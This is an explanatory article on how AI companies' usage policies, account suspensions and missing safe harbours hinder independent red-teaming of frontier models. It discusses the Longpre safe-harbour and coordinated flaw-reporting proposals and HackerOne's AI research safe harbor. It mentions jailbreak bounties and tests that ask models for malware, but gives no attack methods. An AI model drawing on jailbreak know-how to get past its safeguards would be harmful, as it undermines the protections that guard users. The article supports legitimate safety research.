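The most capable models of 2026 are harder to access. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 only for approved partners, and the company's credits cover only the standard models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions programmes through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards, including one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. A professor of computer security might qualify, but the policy names no such programme for a political scientist who wants to test whether a model helps with election fraud.

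### The risk of losing an account

An academic can test any public model by buying access, but the test may break the company's rules. For example, someone who checks whether a model will write malware has to ask it for malware, which can lead the company's monitoring system to suspend the account. OpenAI tells researchers whose accounts are suspended to appeal. Anthropic says it will act against accounts in its credit programme whose violations pass its threshold, as it would with any other customer.

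Anthropic makes two exceptions. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption for them, and jailbreak specialists can apply to a programme that pays for the flaws they find. Both are useful, but the first favours researchers with contacts at the company.

Companies have a fair reason for strict rules, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher and may send the same prompts as one. If a company exempted everyone with a university email address, a stolen student account would become valuable. A more self-interested reason is that independent tests can reveal embarrassing flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) argues that this fear keeps most companies from supporting outside testing.

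The same brief reports a review that found none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers. At the time of the review, researchers often had to either wait for programmes that did not reply or risk losing their accounts, according to Stanford HAI. In July 2023, many prominent AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

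In the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and his colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two protections to researchers who test their models in good faith. These are a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against the researchers, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is little help to someone who has lost access halfway through a study. About 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

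In his talk on the paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) explained that to qualify for the protection, researchers would have to test only models the company had listed, avoid harming users or systems, protect private data, and report flaws in advance under an agreed procedure. A company could check whether someone had followed these rules. He also said that researchers without connections to the leading labs feared losing their accounts or a future job there.

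The conditions address much of the worry about misuse, but they work better for the legal promise not to sue than for the technical promise not to suspend accounts. A company can study what someone did before deciding whether to sue, but it has to decide whether to suspend an account while the requests are still coming in, when a careful researcher and a criminal look much the same. Registering projects beforehand would help, but someone would have to approve them, and the slow replies of the existing programmes suggest that approval could also be slow.

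### Reporting flaws and adopting protections

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to work out whom to tell. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on others, and the researcher may not have a contact at any of them. Longpre said academics want to post their findings before a rival does. A public post may give attackers the method before anyone has fixed the problem.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel outline a proposal from a paper with 34 authors, some from Google and Microsoft. Researchers would fill in a standard report that names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. If a bad answer appears only sometimes, they would also report how often. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to every affected developer and set a date for making it public.

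For a small university group, the main benefit of the proposal would be that a single report reached every company. The group would also know how long it had to wait before publishing, without negotiating the delay with a company's lawyers. But the centre would find these reports hard to check. Software firms can usually reproduce a security flaw exactly, while a language model may give a dangerous answer once in fifty tries, so the centre would need enough staff and compute to run the checks.

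Longpre and Appel also want developers to pay for a wider range of flaws. Companies that include AI in their reward programmes often pay only for security flaws. A researcher who found that a chatbot encouraged self-harm might not qualify, even if the finding mattered more than a software bug.

The law protects security research better than AI safety research. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer bring criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, wants to build on that policy for people who test AI. In January 2026 the company launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of authorisations and legal protections that any organisation can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's 2022 version for ordinary software is widely used.

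It is unclear whether any frontier lab has adopted the proposed safe harbour for AI research. Two months after its launch, Anthropic's credit programme offered no general exemption for researchers who deliberately attack its models, and OpenAI's current terms don't offer one either. Anthropic's exceptions for collaborators and jailbreak specialists protect people it has approved. The safe harbour would also protect researchers the company doesn't know, if they followed the rules.
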